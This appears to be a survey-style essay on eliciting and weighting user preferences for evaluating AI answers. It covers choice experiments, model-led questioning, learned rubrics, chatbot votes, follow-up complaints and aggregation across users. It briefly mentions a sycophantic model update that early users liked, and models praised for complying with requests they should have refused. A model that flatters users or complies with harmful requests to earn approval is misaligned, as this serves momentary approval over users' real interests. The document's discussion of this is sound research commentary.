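Measures such as α-nDCG assume that someone who has just read about one aspect of a subject would rather read about a new aspect than more on the same one. Chandar and Carterette (2012), in *What Qualities Do Users Prefer in Diversity Rankings?*, tested this by showing crowd workers a news article, telling them to assume it contained everything they knew about the subject, and asking which of two other articles they would want next.

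| Option X | Option Y | Votes for X | Votes for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new aspect | The same aspect again | 36 | 44 |
| A new aspect and the same one | A new aspect only | 50 | 30 |
| Two new aspects | One new aspect | 58 | 22 |

The workers clearly preferred articles with two new aspects to articles with one, but they had no clear preference for a new aspect over the same one, even though the task was described as choosing the article with the most new information. The votes differed by subject, with 14 of 20 going to the new aspect on childhood obesity and 15 of 20 going to the same aspect on earthquakes. A later article about the same earthquake may have better damage figures, so an article on the same aspect can still add new facts.

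Some of the tests were traps, in which one option was an exact copy of the article the worker had just read. Workers chose the copy more often than not. Chandar and Carterette suggest that people may like to see information confirmed, or that the workers may have skimmed and missed the duplication. If they were skimming, their other votes are less reliable too. The study was also small. It covered six subjects, and each row of the table comes from 16 sets of articles with five votes each. Counting each set once, by its majority vote, gives 10 to 6 in the second row, which could easily be chance, and 14 to 2 in the third.

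A later paper, *Preference Based Evaluation Measures for Novelty and Diversity* (Chandar and Carterette, 2013), turns such choices into a score for a ranked list. The top document's value is the share of comparisons it wins. The second document's value is the share it wins among people who have just read the top one. The third document has one such value for each document above it, and these are combined by taking either their average or their minimum. If people choose it 60% of the time after reading the first document and 40% after reading the second, its value is 0.5 using the average or 0.4 using the minimum.

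With this method, nobody has to list the aspects of a subject or choose a value for α. It can also reflect users' different purposes. For example, a first-time flyer, a journalist who wants statistics and someone checking the luggage rules might all search for air travel information. The method gives 1.0 to a list that serves all three and 0.9 to a list that serves only two, while α-nDCG gives both lists 1.0. But Chandar and Carterette tested the measure on simulated users, who always chose the document with more of the aspects assigned to them. These tests show that the arithmetic works as intended, but they don't show whether real readers would agree with the scores.

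### Questions from a model

A choice experiment covers only the attributes its designer thought of, but a language model can ask open questions and follow up on the replies. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They had GPT-4 question people for five minutes on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some people answered yes-or-no questions, some answered open questions, and some judged examples that GPT-4 invented. GPT-4 then read the conversation and estimated how likely the person was to say yes to each new case.

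For comparison, some of the study's 388 participants instead wrote a short paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing articles. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs on all three topics, though the evidence on the stolen bread topic was too weak to be sure. Across all kinds of questions, GATE did better than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when speed counted too. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less.

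For email addresses, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. This may be noise, but some participants described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Similarly, someone who asks for short answers might want long ones on some subjects.

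None of the three topics concerned the quality of an answer. Five minutes is also a lot to ask of someone with a quick question. A model could spread its questions over many conversations, for instance by asking once whether the user wants background or only the figure. Newer models would probably ask better questions than the 2023 version of GPT-4.

Researchers have also tried replacing real users with simulated ones. *Your Reviews Replicate You* proposes running choice experiments on language models that imitate customers based on their reviews. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented people, it simulated humans well on questions about articles and email addresses but not on those about stealing bread. A designer who relied on simulated users would therefore still need real ones to find out where the simulation fails.

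*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) combines choices with questions. Two options usually differ in many ways, and a choice doesn't reveal which difference mattered. In the paper's example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes and didn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats both explanations as equally plausible.

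One method has a language model list reasons for choosing each option and condense them into a few named preferences, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. After each choice, the system shows the user what it has inferred, and the user can confirm, remove or change it. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the named preferences improved predictions of new choices, and users' corrections made the predictions better still.

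Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the first part of the method to language models' answers, but did not test it on people. Fifteen named preferences captured about 6% of the variation among answers, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. A short list of named preferences may leave out much of what distinguishes one answer from another.

### Rubrics learned from one person's writing

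Some users have already left a record of their tastes in what they write. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* turns this record into a personal rubric in three steps:

1. A language model reads some of the user's past texts and proposes criteria, each covering a single feature of style, structure or content.
2. A judge checks each criterion against those texts and drops any that the user doesn't meet consistently.
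3. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to propose criteria that the user's own text meets better than machine-written imitations do.

The score for a new text is the share of the criteria that it meets. To test the rubrics, the researchers used a stricter standard and counted how often a text met every criterion in its user's rubric:

| Text | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
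|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| Best machine imitation | 90.5% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| Machine text without personalization | 27.2% | 21.9% | 33.1% |

The rubrics easily separate a user's writing from generic text but are much worse at separating it from the best imitation, with gaps of only 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The third step is essential. When the researchers rewarded the model only for criteria that the user's text met, it proposed criteria so lenient that almost every Amazon review passed, regardless of who or what wrote it. Training also made the method usable for more people. The model produced a valid rubric for only 49% to 75% of users before training and for at least 99% afterward.

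The method has a serious limitation as a way to learn what users want from an answer, because people don't necessarily want answers written the way they write. Someone who writes two-line product reviews may want a detailed explanation of a medical test. Checking that a criterion fits all the past texts doesn't help, since a person can always write in a certain style without preferring it in answers. The method suits a system that drafts text in the user's name much better than one that answers the user's questions.

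### Preferences in existing votes

Several recent projects use the large numbers of votes collected by chatbot sites to try to work out what voters were responding to. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a neural network that breaks each answer's embedding down into a small number of interpretable features, and then examines which features go with winning. In seven collections of votes, a few features accounted for most of the signal found by black-box models, which predict the winner without showing why. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at five to ten concepts per collection and gave the example of an answer with several paragraphs and headers.

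Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its voters express. If both answers in every pair had headings, the votes would contain no evidence about headings, however strongly people felt about them. A rubric designer could mistake this lack of evidence for indifference and leave layout out.

Other projects use language models to put preferences into words. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) had a model explain individual votes from a set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. When one answer used a single line of code, for example, the model named conciseness as the preference. A rubric would also need to specify whether the voter wanted more conciseness or less, which the label alone doesn't show. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a set of votes into a short list of written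 principles, which can describe the preferences of one person or a group.

These methods take little effort because the votes already exist, and a designer can read the results and object to them. But nobody varied the answers' attributes independently, so an apparent preference for headings may be a preference for the extra facts that came with them. The named preferences are good candidates for a choice experiment, which could test each one separately.

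### Follow-ups, edits and abandonment

People's follow-up messages also reveal what they think of an answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined these messages in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. Liu, Zhang and Choi read 109 conversations and marked each message as praise, a complaint or neither. Complaints included rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and asking for missing information. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

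Praise was a poor guide to whether an answer was good. The requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, because some users thanked the model for complying with requests it should have refused. A scoring rule that treated thanks as success would reward the model for complying with them.

Complaints are more informative because they often state what was missing. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each request that had drawn a complaint, one based on the request alone and one that also took the complaint into account. Another model then judged which was better. This judge preferred the answer informed by the complaint 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint. A judge that isn't given the complaint can therefore mark an answer down for including what the user later asked for.

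They then trained Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on the new answers. MT-Bench has short questions, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests. The results for WildChat were:

| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

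Using the complaints helped with short questions but did harm with long ones. Liu and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that the model learned to guess at unstated wishes, which helps when a request is vague but not when it is already precise. A developer who counted complaints automatically could also miss most of them, since GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages the researchers had marked as feedback.

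Edits are more specific than complaints. A user who deletes the last two paragraphs of a draft has shown which words they didn't need, and some researchers have trained models on such changes. But people also edit a text to make it sound like themselves, and they edit only text they plan to use, so someone who asks a question out of curiosity leaves no edits.

Abandonment, when the user stops, is the hardest behavior to interpret. A person who asked for AARP's joining age and closed the window after reading one line may have been satisfied, and so may someone who stopped halfway through a long answer after finding the right sentence. Others leave because they have given up. A developer could ask a random sample of users who left whether they got what they needed, and use the replies to estimate how often leaving means success for each kind of question.

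### Conflicting evidence about one user

These methods can give different answers about the same person. The participant who wrote a rule against ".edu" addresses and then accepted one stated one preference and showed another. Behavior is an imperfect guide to preferences because it also reflects habits and lapses of attention. Many people open articles with eye-catching headlines but would say, after some thought, that they want fewer such headlines. Asking users to confirm or correct what a system infers, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do, at least reveals the conflict.

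Users may also approve of an answer that doesn't benefit them later. The best-known example is OpenAI's sycophantic update, which early users liked. Study aids are a less dramatic one. Ter Hoeve and colleagues cite research from 1980 in which students who used a ready-made summary did better on a range of study activities than those who didn't. Yet a few students in their own survey couldn't imagine using one, and some of them said that writing a summary themselves helped them learn. A student may be grateful for a finished summary but remember less in the exam. Developers could detect this with a test two weeks later, but not with satisfaction ratings. They can't wait for such tests with every version of a model, but they could run them occasionally to find out which kinds of approval predict a benefit.

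### Users who differ from one another

Even a designer who knew every user's preferences would have to decide what to do when they conflict. Averaging utilities can hide disagreement, just as averaging ratings does. Suppose that an essential fact is again worth 0.6 to everyone, but 100 extra words lower utility by 0.6 for half of the users and raise it by 0.2 for the rest. The average change is −0.2, as in the earlier example, so a designer using the average would allow up to 300 extra words per fact. Half of the users would accept only 100, while the rest would welcome any number.

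The four AARP answers show how this affects a ranking. Suppose four invented users all value a vital fact at 0.6 but differ in their other preferences. At 20 words per 100 characters, answer A has 60 words, B has 240, C has 40 and D has 120. B states four vital facts and four okay ones, each once, because its single sentence about endorsement income matches two entries in the key.

| User | Okay fact | Repeated fact | 100 words | A | B | C | D |
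|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper reader | 0.05 | 0 | −0.2 | **2.28** | 2.12 | 1.72 | 2.16 |
| Student | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | 2.34 | **3.36** | 1.76 | 2.28 |
| Person on a phone | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.00 | −7.20 | **0.20** | −2.40 |
| Listener | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 2.28 | 2.12 | 1.72 | **2.56** |

Each answer is best for at least one user. A has only 20 more words than C and one more vital fact, so the person on a phone must be very impatient to prefer C. The extra words must lower A's utility for that person by more than 0.6, which is 15 times as much as they would for the newspaper reader. A choice experiment could establish whether many people are that impatient. Averaging the four rows puts A first, although only one of the four users prefers it, and assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone.

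One response is to report separate scores for coverage, brevity, accuracy and so on, and let readers combine them. This keeps the designer's preferences out of the result, but leaves the weighting to people who may not know how much brevity they would give up for coverage. Separate scores also don't determine which of two answers a training algorithm such as GRPO should make more likely, so a developer still has to combine them.

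Another response is to report results by user group. A student could then consult the students' ranking. This requires much more data. Wang and colleagues used a rule of thumb for the smallest adequate sample in a choice experiment:

respondents = 500 × levels of the most varied attribute ÷ (choices per person × options per choice)

For their design, this gives 500 × 5 ÷ (6 × 2), or 209 people. Separate results for ten groups would need about 2,090. The groups are also hard to define, because the same person may be a student in the morning and check facts on a phone in the afternoon. Grouping results by what people are trying to do probably works better than by who they are.

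User-controlled settings remove the need to assign people to groups. A user could ask for brief answers by default, or a model could occasionally prompt for a preference and store the reply. Evaluators would then state the setting in the prompt and score how well the model follows it, much as Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for an error. Many people will probably never change a setting, though, so the developer's default would still determine what they are assumed to want. Learning preferences automatically would reach these people, but Li and colleagues warn that a little information about someone can reveal much more than they meant to share.

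The argument against all of these is that a single fixed score makes systems comparable. Suppose model X scores 0.9 for coverage and 0.5 for brevity, while model Y scores 0.7 and 0.8. X comes first only if coverage has more than 60% of the weight. If each developer can choose the weights after seeing the results, both can claim to have the better model. A fixed rule prevents this, lets researchers compare this year's systems with last year's, and gives buyers who can't run a study a basis for choosing.

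Scores can be compared as long as the weights stay the same, so comparability is no reason to keep arbitrary weights. An evaluator could estimate the weights in a choice experiment with the system's intended users, fix them before testing any system, and publish the trade-off in plain terms, such as "users would read 300 more words to get one essential fact." If the separate scores appear next to the total, someone who would read only 100 more words for that fact can use them to rank the systems differently.
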